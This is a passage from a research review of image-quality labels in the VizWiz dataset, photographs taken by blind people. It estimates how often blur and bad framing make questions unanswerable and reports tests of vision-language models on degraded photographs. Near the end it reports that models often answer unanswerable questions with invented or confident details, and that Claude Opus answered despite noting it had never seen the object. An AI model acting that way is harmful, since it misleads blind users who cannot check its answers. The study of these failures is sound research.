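They offer two explanations. The first is that existing programs learned from clean images damaged artificially, for example by compression or added blur, and this damage differs from what a badly aimed or focused phone produces. The second is that overall quality differs from recognizability. A dim, grainy photograph of a banana scores badly even though anyone can see the banana, while a sharp, evenly lit close-up of some unidentifiable surface might score well.

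The five quality scores failed even though recognizability can be predicted from an image. Chiu and colleagues also trained a neural network on part of the dataset, using the workers' labels. It found 75.1 percent of the unrecognizable photographs in the test set, with an average precision of 80.0, compared with 16.6 for random guessing. A much simpler program, which relied on distinctive points such as corners, found only 42.3 percent of the unrecognizable photographs, but 87.2 percent of those it labeled unrecognizable were labeled correctly. Both programs were trained on examples of what people could and could not recognize, while the five quality scores were produced without such examples.

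Another experiment fits the explanation about artificial damage. Gurari and colleagues trained a captioning program on the VizWiz photographs, then trained it again with an artificially blurred copy of every photograph added, hoping it would cope better with poor images. Its score on CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches those written by people, fell from 60.5 to 56.2. They suspect that artificial blur is a poor imitation of real quality problems. However, they tried only one strength of blur, and many of the photographs were already blurred. Some of the copies may also have kept captions that mentioned details that were no longer visible.

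*Helping Visually Impaired People Take Better Quality Pictures* (Mandal, Ghadiyaram and colleagues, 2023) collected quality ratings for VizWiz photographs, which were taken by blind people. It retrained several image-quality programs on such photographs and tested how well each reproduced the ratings, using rank correlation. This is 1 if the program puts the photographs in the same order as people do and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. BRISQUE reached 0.71, NIMA 0.83 and the best programs 0.90. The correlation between two random halves of the human raters was 0.93, so the best programs had little room for improvement.

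Quality scores can therefore work well on VizWiz photographs if they are trained on similar ones, which supports the explanation about artificial damage. But the scores in this study were trained to predict how good people thought the pictures looked, so the high correlations don't show that they would separate recognizable from unrecognizable photographs. If overall quality and recognizability are different things, the retrained scores might still fail at that.

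### Perceived quality in the LIVE-Meta database

Mandal and colleagues collected their ratings in the LIVE-Meta database, which contains 39,660 VizWiz photographs and one smaller patch cut from each. The ratings came from 3,945 people, and about 2.7 million remained after unreliable ones were removed, or roughly 34 for each photograph and each patch. The Laboratory for Image and Video Engineering (LIVE) at the University of Texas at Austin provides the database for free.

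Participants moved a slider from 0 to 100, with marks from "bad" to "excellent", and then ticked the distortions they saw. The differences from the 2020 labels are considerable:

| | VizWiz-QualityIssues | LIVE-Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Main judgment | Whether one can recognize the content | How good the picture looks, from 0 to 100 |
| People per image | 5 | About 34 |
| Flaws on the list | Blur, too bright, too dark, obstruction, bad framing, rotation | Out of focus, shaky, too bright, too dark, grainy |
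| How votes become labels | Two of five | Share of raters who ticked the flaw |
| Parts of images | None | One patch per photograph |

The two studies also differed in how people viewed the photographs. Chiu and colleagues let workers enlarge and rotate a picture to find out what it showed. Mandal and colleagues required a browser zoom of 100 percent, which makes sense for judging how a picture looks at normal size. A photograph of a medicine bottle with a small, faint label could look poor at that size, but a worker who zoomed in might have been able to read the label.

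LIVE-Meta leaves out framing, rotation and obstruction because Mandal and colleagues wanted to concentrate on technical distortions. It therefore lacks the most common flaw in VizWiz-QualityIssues. But it separates blur caused by poor focus from blur caused by camera movement, and photographers need different advice for each. A prototype built on the database tells users to move the phone away from the object if the picture is out of focus, and to hold both steady if it is shaky.

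With about 34 raters, Mandal and colleagues could also test how thresholds affect flaw labels. They turned the votes into yes-or-no labels at 30, 40 and 50 percent agreement, where 40 percent is equivalent to two votes out of five. They also tried counting the three most frequently ticked distortions as present. Agreement between two halves of the raters was 17 to 34 percent lower with these labels than with the vote shares, so Mandal and colleagues kept the shares. The shares distinguish a photograph that 45 percent of people call blurry from one that 95 percent call blurry, while a 40 percent threshold gives both the same label.

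Even so, agreement varied widely by flaw. The correlation between the two halves was 0.75 for poor focus and 0.60 for darkness, but only 0.35 for graininess. Labels based on five workers are probably even noisier, because averages over many people vary less than individual votes.

The patches cover 40 percent of a photograph's width and height, or 16 percent of its area (derived). Half come from random places, and half from the spot that a program predicted was most likely to attract attention. Their ratings correlate strongly with those of the whole photographs, at 0.82 for the random patches and 0.86 for the eye-catching ones. One photograph shows why the difference between part and whole matters. People gave it 76.2 out of 100, apparently because the part they were looking at was sharp, but the program that Mandal and colleagues trained predicted 50.2, perhaps because of the blurred background.

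A question about a photograph often depends on an even smaller area, such as a printed expiration date. The date may be sharp in a mostly blurred photograph, or illegible in one that looks good overall. Mandal and colleagues chose their patches without regard to any question, so a patch may not include the area someone asked about.

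## How often poor image quality removes the answer

Working out how often a poor photograph made a question unanswerable requires both the unanswerable label and the unrecognizable label. A question can be unanswerable even when the picture is sharp, and an unrecognizable picture may still be good enough to answer a question about color. Chiu and colleagues compared the two labels, and their published rates are enough to calculate how often each combination occurs.

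### Combining the two labels

They report that 28.7 percent of the questions are unanswerable and 14.8 percent of the photographs are unrecognizable. Among questions about unrecognizable photographs, 58.7 percent are unanswerable. Multiplying the last two rates gives the share of questions with both labels:

$$P(\text{unrecognizable and unanswerable}) = 0.148 \times 0.587 \approx 0.087$$

The other combinations follow by subtraction (all four inner cells are derived):

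| | Unanswerable | Answerable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecognizable photograph | 8.7% | 6.1% | 14.8% |
| Recognizable photograph | 20.0% | 65.2% | 85.2% |
| Total | 28.7% | 71.3% | 100% |

Chiu and colleagues also report the 8.7 percent figure. In one version of their prediction network, they counted a photograph as unrecognizable only if its question was also unanswerable, which lowered the share of unrecognizable photographs from 14.8 to 8.7 percent.

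The share of unrecognizable photographs seems to be nearly the same among photographs that came with a question as among all 39,181, where it is 14.8 percent and 17 percent have no question. According to the same study, 30.2 percent of unanswerable questions and 8.5 percent of answerable ones are about unrecognizable photographs. Unanswerable questions make up 28.7 percent of the total and answerable ones 71.3 percent, so the weighted average is 14.7 percent (derived).

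Surprisingly, people answered many questions about photographs that others had found unrecognizable, and most of the unanswerable questions were about photographs that people could describe.

### Answered questions about unrecognizable photographs

About 41 percent of the questions about unrecognizable photographs are answerable (6.1 out of 14.8, derived). This is partly because different workers gave the two labels, and the labels have different agreement thresholds. A photograph counts as unrecognizable if at least two of five workers say so, but a question counts as unanswerable only if at least five of ten give up.

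Suppose each person who looks at a photograph has a 40 percent chance of giving up, whether the task is to describe it or to answer a question about it. The chance that at least two of five people give up is 66 percent, while the chance that at least five of ten do is 37 percent (derived, assuming people decide independently). The photograph would usually be labeled unrecognizable and its question would usually be labeled answerable, even though people found both tasks equally hard.

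Describing a photograph was also harder than answering a question about it, because the worker had to write a sentence about whatever was in it, with no hint of what that might be. A worker who sees the question "What color is this shirt?" knows that there is a shirt and only has to name a color. A worker asked whether the lights are on can tell from a nearly black photograph that they are off.

Some of the questions in the 6.1 percent probably drew only guesses, which the instructions encouraged and which count as answers under the half rule. The published rates don't separate these questions from those with a visible answer.

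Even so, some questions about unrecognizable photographs can still be answered. A benchmark that dropped all of these photographs would also drop about 9 percent of the answerable questions (6.1 out of 71.3, derived), and many of those would be easy questions that can be answered even when the image is badly damaged.

### Unanswerable questions about recognizable photographs

About 70 percent of the unanswerable questions are about recognizable photographs (20.0 out of 28.7, derived). Chiu and colleagues describe these as cases where the content of interest is outside the field of view. That description fits a question about an expiration date on the far side of a carton, but not the recordings that contain no question, which would be unanswerable with any photograph.

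Chiu and colleagues' scheme also doesn't fit pictures that are clear enough overall but have lost fine detail to poor quality. A blurred photograph of a medicine bottle is recognizable if it can be described as "a person holding a white bottle with a blue label." If the question is how many tablets to take, though, the blur may have made the answer unreadable. A steadier photograph of the same side of the bottle would have shown the answer, so it was lost to poor quality, but the scheme classifies it as missing content.

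The distinction matters because it was intended as advice for photographers. If the dose is in the picture but unreadable, someone who is told that it is missing might turn the bottle around and photograph the wrong side.

Their best network, from 2020, identified the unrecognizable photographs among those with unanswerable questions with an average precision of 87.7, compared with 31.1 for random guessing. But it learned the distinction from the same labels, so this score doesn't show that it could tell answers lost to poor image quality from content missing from the photograph.

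### Estimating the effect of quality

One simple estimate compares unrecognizable photographs with recognizable ones. Among questions about recognizable photographs, 20.0 / 85.2 = 23.5 percent are unanswerable (derived). If unrecognizable photographs had the same rate, it would apply to the whole dataset, and the share of unanswerable questions would fall from 28.7 to 23.5 percent:

$$\text{excess} = P(\text{unrecognizable}) \times (0.587 - 0.235) = 0.148 \times 0.352 \approx 0.052$$

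Unrecognizable images would therefore account for about 5 of the 28.7 percentage points, or 18 percent of the unanswerable questions (derived). The 5 points are less than the 8.7 percent in the table because some questions could not be answered from any photograph.

The estimate assumes that poor quality removed no answers from the recognizable photographs, although it can, as in the medicine bottle example. Photographs labeled as having no flaws are a better comparison group. Chiu and colleagues report that 16.4 percent of questions about these photographs are unanswerable. If every photograph had this rate, the overall unanswerable rate would fall by 12.3 percentage points, a 43 percent reduction (derived).

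One can divide the 12.3 points between the two groups of photographs:

$$0.148 \times (0.587 - 0.164) + 0.852 \times (0.235 - 0.164) \approx 0.063 + 0.060$$

About half of the excess comes from recognizable photographs. If the excess is due to poor image quality, the unrecognizable label misses about half of the lost answers.

The estimate also assumes that questions about flawed and unflawed photographs would have been answerable equally often if the image quality had been the same. This may not hold. A photographer who misses the soup can entirely may get an unrecognizable close-up of the kitchen counter. The question would still be unanswerable if the counter were in focus, so counting it among the answers lost to poor image quality makes the estimate too high.

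Errors in the labels probably have the opposite effect, shrinking the measured excess. Under the two-vote threshold, many photographs are labeled unrecognizable even though most workers could describe them. Mixing these with photographs that really show nothing makes the unrecognizable group more like the recognizable one.

Chiu and colleagues also report how often questions are unanswerable for each flaw. The table adds the rate for photographs without the flaw, and how far the overall rate of 28.7 percent would fall if all photographs had that lower rate:

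| Flaw | Unanswerable, with the flaw | Unanswerable, without it (derived) | Excess in points (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 40.7% | 20% | 8.3 |
| Bad framing | 34.1% | 22% | 6.8 |
| Too bright | 52.1% | 27% | 1.3 |
| Too dark | 50.0% | 27% | 1.3 |
| Obstruction | 54.2% | 28% | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 29.3% | 29% | 0.1 |

Obstruction is the worst flaw for an individual question, but blur and bad framing matter most for the dataset because they are so common. Adding up the excesses would count many photographs more than once because they have several flaws. A blurred photograph with a finger over part of the lens, for example, contributes to two rows.

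As a rough upper limit, poor quality accounts for at most about 21 of the 28.7 points. Photographs labeled free of flaws account for 27.7 percent of the unanswerable questions, or about 8 points (derived). At least two people saw nothing wrong with each of these photographs, so poor quality probably isn't why the answer is missing. The limit is generous because it includes every other unanswerable question, whatever the cause.

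### Whether bad framing is degradation

The 12.3-point estimate counts bad framing as poor quality. But the bad-framing label means that part of a necessary item is outside the picture, and that part is missing content, however sharp the rest is. By this definition, an answer on the cut-off half of a milk carton doesn't count as lost.

The difference matters little to the photographer, who needs to take another photograph either way. A benchmark that crops clean images can also reasonably count the cropping as degradation, because the answer was visible in the original and the cropping removed it. VizWiz has no wider originals to show whether the answer was just outside the frame or on the other side of the carton.

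To estimate the effect of blur without that of framing, one has to allow for blurred photographs also being badly framed more often than others. A simple model does this by giving each flaw a fixed effect:

$$P(\text{unanswerable}) = a + b \cdot \text{blur} + f \cdot \text{framing}$$

Here *blur* and *framing* are 1 if the photograph has the flaw and 0 if not. Fitting the model by least squares requires only the overall rates and how often each pair of labels occurs together, not the individual photographs. Both follow from the published figures, including Chiu and colleagues' interrelation index. The result is *a* ≈ 0.16, *b* ≈ 0.19 and *f* ≈ 0.09 (derived).

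Blur raises the chance of an unanswerable question by about 19 points and bad framing by about 9. Since 41.0 percent of photographs are blurred and 55.6 percent are badly framed, blur accounts for about 7.7 of the 28.7 points and bad framing for about 5.2 (derived). The model predicts that 16 percent of questions are unanswerable when a photograph has neither flaw, close to the published 16.4 percent for photographs labeled free of flaws, which the fit didn't use.

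The estimates under each reading of bad framing are therefore:

| Bad framing counts as | Points out of 28.7 (derived) | Share of unanswerable questions (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| Degradation | 12 to 13 | 43 to 45% |
| Missing content | About 8 | About 27% |

The lower estimate leaves out darkness, brightness and obstruction, which would add a little. The model also adds the effects of blur and framing together, which may be wrong. If the expiration date is outside the frame, for example, blur can't make the question any harder to answer.

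The framing label is uncertain because the workers who gave it didn't know the question. They had to decide from the picture alone which items were "necessary". A photograph of half a cereal box gets the label even if the question is what brand the cereal is and the name is clearly visible. This may be why the share of photographs labelled as badly framed is not much lower for answerable questions (51.4 percent) than for unanswerable ones (66.2 percent).

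### Reasons that workers gave in 2019

Instead of comparing rates, one can ask people why a question didn't get a clear answer. Bhattacharya and colleagues came close to doing this in their study of why answers differ, in which five workers labeled each question. Two of the reasons on their list concern the photograph:

- "Low quality image" meant that the picture was too small, out of focus or otherwise poor, or that nothing was visible.
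- "Answer not present" meant that the picture was good but didn't contain the answer, so that some of the ten answers were guesses.

With a threshold of two votes, 23.8 percent of 29,921 VizWiz questions had the low-quality label, compared with 2.6 percent of 15,034 questions from VQA 2.0, the second version of the dataset based on COCO photographs. Workers used the same list for both datasets, so the difference is good evidence that poor image quality is much more of a problem in VizWiz than in photographs from the web.

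However, the 23.8 percent measures how often low image quality explains why people's answers differ, not how often it removes the answer. If six people read "tomato" on a slightly blurred can and four give up, low image quality explains the difference, but the question is still answerable.

Chen, Anjum and Gurari (2023) provide some evidence in *VQA Therapy* that the low-quality label appears even on questions whose answers people could point to in the photograph. They selected questions with at least two different valid answers and had workers outline the part of the photograph that supported each answer. When they looked up the 2019 reason labels for these questions, the frequency of the low-quality label still differed by more than 10 percent between VizWiz and VQA 2.0.

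The 2019 study also left out questions whose ten answers were identical, since there was no difference to explain. This removed the clearest failures, such as an all-black photograph for which all ten workers wrote "unsuitable image", as well as easy questions that everyone answered correctly. The 2018 release has 1,252 more questions than the study covered. The rate would be 22.8 percent if none of them had poor photographs and 26.9 percent if all of them did (derived), so the omission makes little difference to the total.

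The two reasons should never apply to the same question, because "answer not present" requires a good picture. Workers often chose both anyway. Bhattacharya and colleagues measured the overlap with an index adapted from research on how people judge causes:

$$C(A,B) = \frac{P(B \mid A) - P(B \mid \text{not } A)}{1 - P(B \mid \text{not } A)}$$

For VizWiz, the index from "low quality image" to "answer not present" is 0.44, and the index in the other direction is 0.33. An index of 0.44 means that when the low-quality label is present, the rate of "answer not present" is 44 percent of the way from its rate without that label to 100 percent. Neither index is a share of questions.

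Solving the two equations together, with 23.8 percent as the rate for low quality, gives the actual overlap. About 14 percent of the questions have both labels, and about 32 percent have the label "answer not present" (both derived). Random guessing had an average precision of 33.7 for "answer not present", which supports the 32 percent figure because the average precision of random guessing roughly equals how common a label is.

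More than half of the questions with the low-quality label (57 percent, derived) are also labeled as missing an answer. Some of this overlap comes from the threshold, since a question can get both labels when two workers choose one reason and two others choose the other. A single worker might also choose both reasons, for example when a photo of a milk carton is blurred and shows no date.

The 14 percent with both labels is close to the estimate of 12 to 13 points for all flaws. This only weakly supports the estimate, because the blurred carton can have both labels even if the date is on its far side.

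Experiments with prediction networks suggest that the two labels do capture partly different problems. Bhattacharya and colleagues trained one network on the photographs alone and another on the questions alone, with these average precisions on VizWiz:

| Input | Low quality image | Answer not present |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 23.6 | 33.7 |
| Question alone | 35.9 | 54.7 |
| Image alone | 55.4 | 50.7 |

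These are 2019 networks, and newer ones might do better. Still, the image was much more useful than the question for predicting low quality, while the question was slightly more useful for predicting a missing answer. This would make sense if no photograph is likely to answer some questions, such as those about tomorrow's plans.

The question alone also predicted low quality better than chance. Some kinds of questions apparently come with poor photographs more often, perhaps because reading small print means holding the phone close, where focusing is harder. Workers may also notice poor quality more when a question depends on detail. In either case, flawed and flawless photographs come with different mixes of questions, so some of the 12.3-point excess may reflect what people asked rather than how well they photographed it.

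The labels are also fairly noisy. In their supplement, Bhattacharya and colleagues measured agreement between pairs of workers in three ways, including Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. All three measures were most often near 0.5, so a different threshold could change the 23.8 percent considerably.

### Medication packages

How often poor image quality removes the answer depends on the detail someone needs, which an average over all questions hides. Davis, Xie and Gurari (2020), in *Quality of images showing medication packaging from individuals with vision impairments*, studied the problems VizWiz users had in getting information about their medication. (This is Nathan Davis, not the Davis who listed thirteen reasons for having no answer.) Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *It's trained by non-disabled people* that Davis and colleagues examined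 265 photographs of medication packages, of which only 46 percent were legible.

The other 54 percent is more than three times the rate of unrecognizable photographs in the whole dataset (derived). Sampling error with 265 photographs is only about 6 points in either direction (derived), which is too small to explain the difference. A more likely reason is that reading a package is harder than recognizing it. Most people can tell a pill bottle from a soup can in a blurred photograph, but the name and strength of the medicine may be in print too small to read.

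Garg and colleagues show photographs of household products, including a box of cake mix, that sighted people can still identify despite blur, bad framing and rotation. The name on such a box is large, and the box's colors and shape also help. The same blur could make the dose on a medicine bottle unreadable.

However, some questions can be answered from a photograph with illegible text, such as which of two boxes is blue. Other questions can't be answered even when the text is legible, because the photograph doesn't show the side of the package that lists the ingredients. The 54 percent is therefore not a rate of lost answers, but it shows how misleading a single rate for all questions would be. For example, if blur left 80 percent of color questions and 20 percent of small-print questions answerable, an average of 50 percent would be 30 points off for each type.

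### How selection affects the rates

All the estimates compare different photographs, each with its own question, because no VizWiz photograph has a clean copy. The dataset also leaves out many photographs that users took, which can change the rates in either direction.

Gurari and colleagues had permission to share only about two thirds of the questions (derived). If people were less willing to share questions about mail or medicine, the dataset has too few questions that depend on small print, and its average rate of answers lost to poor image quality is probably too low.

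Privacy filtering also affects the rates. If the questions about all 578 low-quality photographs it removed were unanswerable, keeping them would have raised the unanswerable rate from 28.7 to about 30.0 percent (derived). The true effect must be smaller, since some of those questions surely had answers.

Removing questions with legible private information may have had a larger effect in the other direction. Crowd workers flagged 4,626 questions for this reason, and the experts removed 895 more for personal details and 377 for revealing a location. If all 5,898 were answerable, keeping them would have lowered the unanswerable rate to about 24.1 percent (derived). This is also an extreme assumption, because a photograph can show part of someone's face and still not answer the question.

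The filtering could affect photographs of medication packages more than most others. Gurari and colleagues list prescriptions among the personal information to remove, and reviewers could recognize a legible prescription more easily than an illegible one. The packages that stayed in the dataset may therefore be less legible than the full set people photographed.

The photographs also date from the four years after May 2011. Newer phones focus faster and take better pictures in dark rooms, which should reduce blur and poor lighting. They help less with framing, because a blind photographer still can't see whether the object is in the picture. In a March 2025 survey of 86 blind and low-vision people, Garg and colleagues found that taking a good photograph was still the hardest part for many, even with apps that offer guidance. The VizWiz rates may be too high for today's phones, but the survey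 suggests that the problem persists.

Finally, sighted workers decided what counted as an answer. Gurari and colleagues wanted the answers to represent the common sense of sighted people, and the photographers did not judge whether the new answers were useful. A coarse answer such as "soup" therefore counts even if the person holding the can wanted to know which kind. When people wanted details like this, the share who didn't get what they needed is probably higher than the unanswerable rate.

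## Model errors on degraded photographs that people can still read

When a model gives a wrong answer about a blurred photograph, the blur may have removed the answer, or the model may have failed to read an answer that is still there. A better model would help only in the second case. To tell the two apart, researchers need obviously flawed photographs whose content people could still identify. Garg and colleagues assembled such a set from VizWiz and tested four vision-language models on it.

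### Choosing photographs that people could identify

They started with the 23,431 training photographs. They kept a photograph if no more than two of the five crowd workers had marked it unrecognizable and if workers had noticed text in it, since most products have some. A photograph went into the high-quality group if at least four workers had ticked "no flaws" and no more than one had ticked any particular flaw. It went into the low-quality group if at least four had ticked the same flaw.

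Four researchers looked through both groups for photographs of a single packaged product. They left out clothing, books and money, among other things, because these are hard to identify with certainty. This produced 729 high-quality and 1,696 low-quality photographs. For each, they wrote down the product, the brand and the variety, such as "kidney beans", "Great Value" and "light red". A second researcher checked every entry, and the team dropped photographs whose product it couldn't establish.

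This step removed about a third of the low-quality photographs (derived), leaving 1,130, and none of the 729 high-quality ones. Most crowd workers had been able to describe the removed photographs. Some showed only a barcode and not the product's name. In others the name had presumably become unreadable.

Each model then wrote a caption for every photograph. The researchers checked all 7,436 captions by hand without knowing which model had written which. A caption was correct only if it gave the product, brand and variety without a serious error. A caption that called fried chicken "grilled chicken", for example, was incorrect.

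### Accuracy with one flaw and with several

| Photographs | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Low quality, all | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Bad framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
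| Blur and framing | 242 | 71.1% | 67.8% | 36.4% | 35.5% |
| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 18.7% |
| Framing and rotation | 146 | 77.4% | 70.5% | 47.3% | 28.1% |
| All three | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |

GPT-4.1 made 11 errors on the high-quality photographs and 284 on the low-quality ones (derived). All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better, but blind people were using some of them. Garg and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 because the apps most popular with their survey participants run on models of that class.

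Photographs with more than one flaw make up 59 percent of the low-quality group. GPT-4.1 was right on 69.4 percent of these, compared with 82.8 percent of photographs with only one flaw. Some of the rows are small, so some differences may be due to chance. For example, GPT-4.1 scored 6 points lower on photographs with blur and rotation than on those with all three flaws, but with only 75 and 132 photographs, that gap could easily be chance (derived).

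The wrong captions were often specific. GPT-4.1 correctly identified a can of kidney beans in a blurred photograph, but Gemini described it as sliced strawberries in syrup, Llama as tomato soup and Molmo as turkey chili. A blind person cannot easily tell which of these captions is right.

### What the regression adds

Because one photograph can have several flaws, Garg and colleagues also used logistic regression to estimate each flaw's effect while accounting for the others. Across all four models, blur lowered the odds of a correct caption (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by 88.3 percent, bad framing by 84.5 percent and rotation by 79.5 percent.

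These numbers sound worse than the drops in accuracy because odds change quickly near 100 percent. For GPT-4.1 and an upright photograph, the fitted equation is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 4.11 - 2.78\,B - 2.50\,F + 2.04\,BF$$

where *p* is the chance of a correct caption and *B* and *F* are 1 if the photograph is blurred or badly framed and 0 if not. Solving for *p* gives these predictions:

| Flaws | Predicted accuracy of GPT-4.1 (derived) |
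|---|---|
| None | 98.4% |
| Bad framing | 83.3% |
| Blur | 79.0% |
| Blur and bad framing | 70.4% |

Blur lowers the odds by 93.8 percent here but accuracy by about 19 points, so changes in odds are a poor way to compare models. Blur lowers Molmo's odds by only 82.4 percent, yet Molmo is far less accurate than GPT-4.1 on blurred photographs. Changes in odds are more useful for comparing image flaws within a single model. Rotation hurt Molmo most, and bad framing hurt Gemini most.

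The last term in the equation is positive, so the second flaw does less damage than the first. Without that term, the equation would predict an accuracy of only 24 percent for photographs with both flaws (derived). Garg and colleagues suggest that once a photograph is bad enough, further damage makes little difference to the models. The selection of photographs may also explain the result. Researchers included a photograph with two serious flaws only if they could still identify the product, so the included photographs are probably unusually legible for ones with two flaws.

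### How much of the drop is the models' fault

The rule for choosing photographs allowed two of the five crowd workers to have called a picture unrecognizable, which is enough for the unrecognizable label in VizWiz. However, none of the 1,130 low-quality photographs had two such votes, and 17 percent had one, so all of them are recognizable by the VizWiz threshold. Five of the high-quality photographs did have two votes.

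The researchers' own check is a bigger problem, because they had more information and time than the models did. They could consult the crowd workers' captions, search the web for pictures of the product and discuss difficult cases, and they spent more than three months on the low-quality photographs, while a model got only one photograph and a prompt. Nobody measured how often a person would name the product, brand and variety correctly from the photograph alone, so the human score is effectively 100 percent by design.

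One photograph shows a blue twelve-pack on which "zero" is readable but the brand is out of frame. The researchers recorded it as Sprite. GPT-4.1 answered Dr Pepper, and the other three models answered Pepsi. If identifying the pack requires comparing it with product pictures on the web, their wrong answers are hardly failures to read. GPT-4.1 and Gemini filled in missing information in the same way when they correctly completed "Tid" and "DS" to Tide Pods.

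The scoring was also strict. Llama lost credit for a box of Chewy Lemonhead & Friends because it wrote "Lemon Head" and left out "chewy". Captions got no credit for expressing uncertainty. For a blurred photo of a Yoplait yogurt, GPT-4.1 described a can but wrote that the brand was not identifiable, while Gemini described a Godiva chocolate. Both captions counted as errors. The prompt told the models not to mention blur or say that an object was only partly visible.

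Two researchers found that two crowd votes were a good sign of blur or bad framing but not of rotation. They therefore relabeled the photographs for rotation, counting a product as rotated if both of them judged it to be more than 45 degrees from upright. After relabeling, 17 photographs that at least four crowd workers had called rotated were in the high-quality group. The rotation results are therefore more reliable than they would have been with the original votes, but they no longer describe the VizWiz label.

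Differences between the products in the two groups don't explain the drop. Rounded labels, as on cans, are more common in the high-quality group, and large panels of text are more common in the low-quality one, but among photographs with neither, GPT-4.1's accuracy still fell from 98.3 to 73.9 percent. A few near-duplicates also suggest that the errors come from the photograph rather than the product. All four models failed on a blurred, sideways box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, with half of the "M" cut off. Three of them got it right in a second photograph, also blurred and sideways, that showed the whole letter.

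Comparing models gives a minimum for how often the weaker ones missed information that was in the photograph. GPT-4.1 identified 846 of the low-quality photographs and Llama identified 498, so GPT-4.1 identified at least 348 that Llama did not. These make up more than half of Llama's errors, and the same calculation gives at least about 61 percent of Molmo's (both derived). A few of GPT-4.1's successes may be lucky guesses, but a brand and a flavor are hard to guess together.

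Comparing GPT-4.1 and Gemini with other models doesn't help much, because no model in the study did clearly better. Much of their drop is probably fragility too, since researchers could verify the products in the photographs. How much depends on how well people do with the same photograph alone. That human accuracy is also needed to divide any drop in a model's accuracy between answers lost from the photograph and model errors.

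### Long answers to unanswerable questions

If people can't answer a question from the photograph, a model should usually decline to answer. Huh, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People*, using 600 VizWiz questions, 230 of them unanswerable. Their dataset, VizWiz-LF, has answers to each question from six models and from one of 20 people experienced in describing images for blind people. The models are now out of date, but the study is still the most detailed comparison of models and people on VizWiz questions of this kind.

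Huh and colleagues counted a reply as declining if any sentence in it said that the question couldn't be answered. They ran each model once with its default prompt and once with an instruction to decline if the picture was too blurry, dark, bright, obstructed or badly framed, or if it didn't show what the question was about. The last column gives the share of declined questions that were labeled unanswerable.

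| Model | Unanswerable questions declined, default | Declined, with instruction | Correctly declined, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 82% | 88% | 60% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 42% | 84% | 64% |
| BLIP-2 | 16% | 73% | 59% |
| Gemini | 14% | 51% | 65% |
| LLaVA | 14% | 74% | 70% |
| InstructBLIP | 10% | 72% | 53% |

By default, four of the six models answered more than 80 percent of the questions that crowd workers had found unanswerable, often with invented details. GPT-4V's default figure is uncertain because another table in the study gives 59 percent for what seems to be the same measure. With the instruction, all the models declined more often, but between 30 and 47 percent of the questions they declined were answerable (derived).

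The definition of declining is broad enough to include a reply that says the label is hard to read and then suggests pasta sauce because of the color, which is arguably the most useful way to decline. It also includes GPT-4V's reply to a question about an expiration date, "Sorry, I can't provide help with that request", which doesn't show that the photograph affected the reply.

Huh and colleagues also asked 20 blind or low-vision people and 20 sighted people to rate answers from GPT-4V, Gemini and the experts. The blind and low-vision participants found all three sources' answers highly plausible, with an average rating of 0.84 out of 1. Sighted participants who could see the photograph rated Gemini's answers significantly less correct than the others. Several blind participants trusted Gemini because its answers rarely expressed uncertainty. A model whose answers never indicate that a photograph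 is too poor can therefore seem more reliable than one whose answers do.

### Results for newer models

Newer models still tend to answer unanswerable questions. *Lost in Contrast* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on 512 questions from the VizWiz validation set, 166 of them unanswerable. When the prompt didn't mention declining, the three 2025 models in the paper's detailed results declined to answer 11 to 23 percent of the unanswerable questions.

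They then added an instruction to decline when necessary and changed how the models choose words. For each word, their method starts from the model's prediction given the photograph and the instruction. It then measures how much the photograph changes the prediction when there is no instruction, and adds this difference where the model's prediction is uncertain. This makes words that the photograph supports more likely without weakening the instruction's effect.

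| Model | Unanswerable declined, plain prompt | Answerable declined, plain prompt (derived) | Unanswerable declined, new method | Answerable declined, new method (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 23% | 1% | 80% | 34% |
| InternVL3.5 | 11% | under 1% | 57% | 12% |
| Qwen3-VL | 16% | under 1% | 78% | 25% |

With the plain prompt, Qwen3-VL declined to answer 27 unanswerable questions and 1 answerable one. With the new method, it declined 129 unanswerable and 88 answerable questions (derived), and its credit for real answers fell by about a quarter. The increase is therefore partly due to the model declining more questions of both kinds, although it still declines unanswerable questions at about three times the rate of answerable ones.

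These are small models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters. He and Chen also tested three commercial models on questions about unedited photographs from outside VizWiz. When simply asked to answer, the commercial models declined only 16.3 percent of the unanswerable questions. When asked whether each question was answerable, they classified 94.9 percent of the unanswerable questions as unanswerable, but also 31.6 percent of the answerable ones (derived). So the models often answer questions even when they can identify them as unanswerable.

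Scoring rules may encourage this. *Seeking in Space* (2026) tests models by having them explore a space and then answer questions about it, and it gives no credit for declining an answerable question. It reports that in 37.4 percent of its runs, Claude Opus noted that it had never seen the object in question and then answered anyway. On a route that showed it everything except that object, Claude Opus declined only 9 of 63 unanswerable questions, while GPT-6.1 Terra declined 84.1 percent of the unanswerable questions. Corruption suites that keep the original answer after degrading the image create the same incentive to answer rather than decline.

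In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), blind and low-vision people kept diaries of their everyday use of an app called VisionPal. Of 549 questions that researchers judged answerable, the app answered 56.6 percent correctly and 14.4 percent incorrectly, and declined 10.8 percent. It did better on visual features such as color (77.1 percent correct) than on identifying objects (57.9 percent). It also gave confident answers when text was unreadable.

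A confident wrong answer also gives the user no reason to take another photograph. *Say It My Way* (2026) collected diaries from blind users of another app, Be My AI. In 5.49 percent of the interactions, the question was unanswerable. In another 10.44 percent, the first photograph wasn't enough to answer the question, but further ones were.

### When a model reads what people could not

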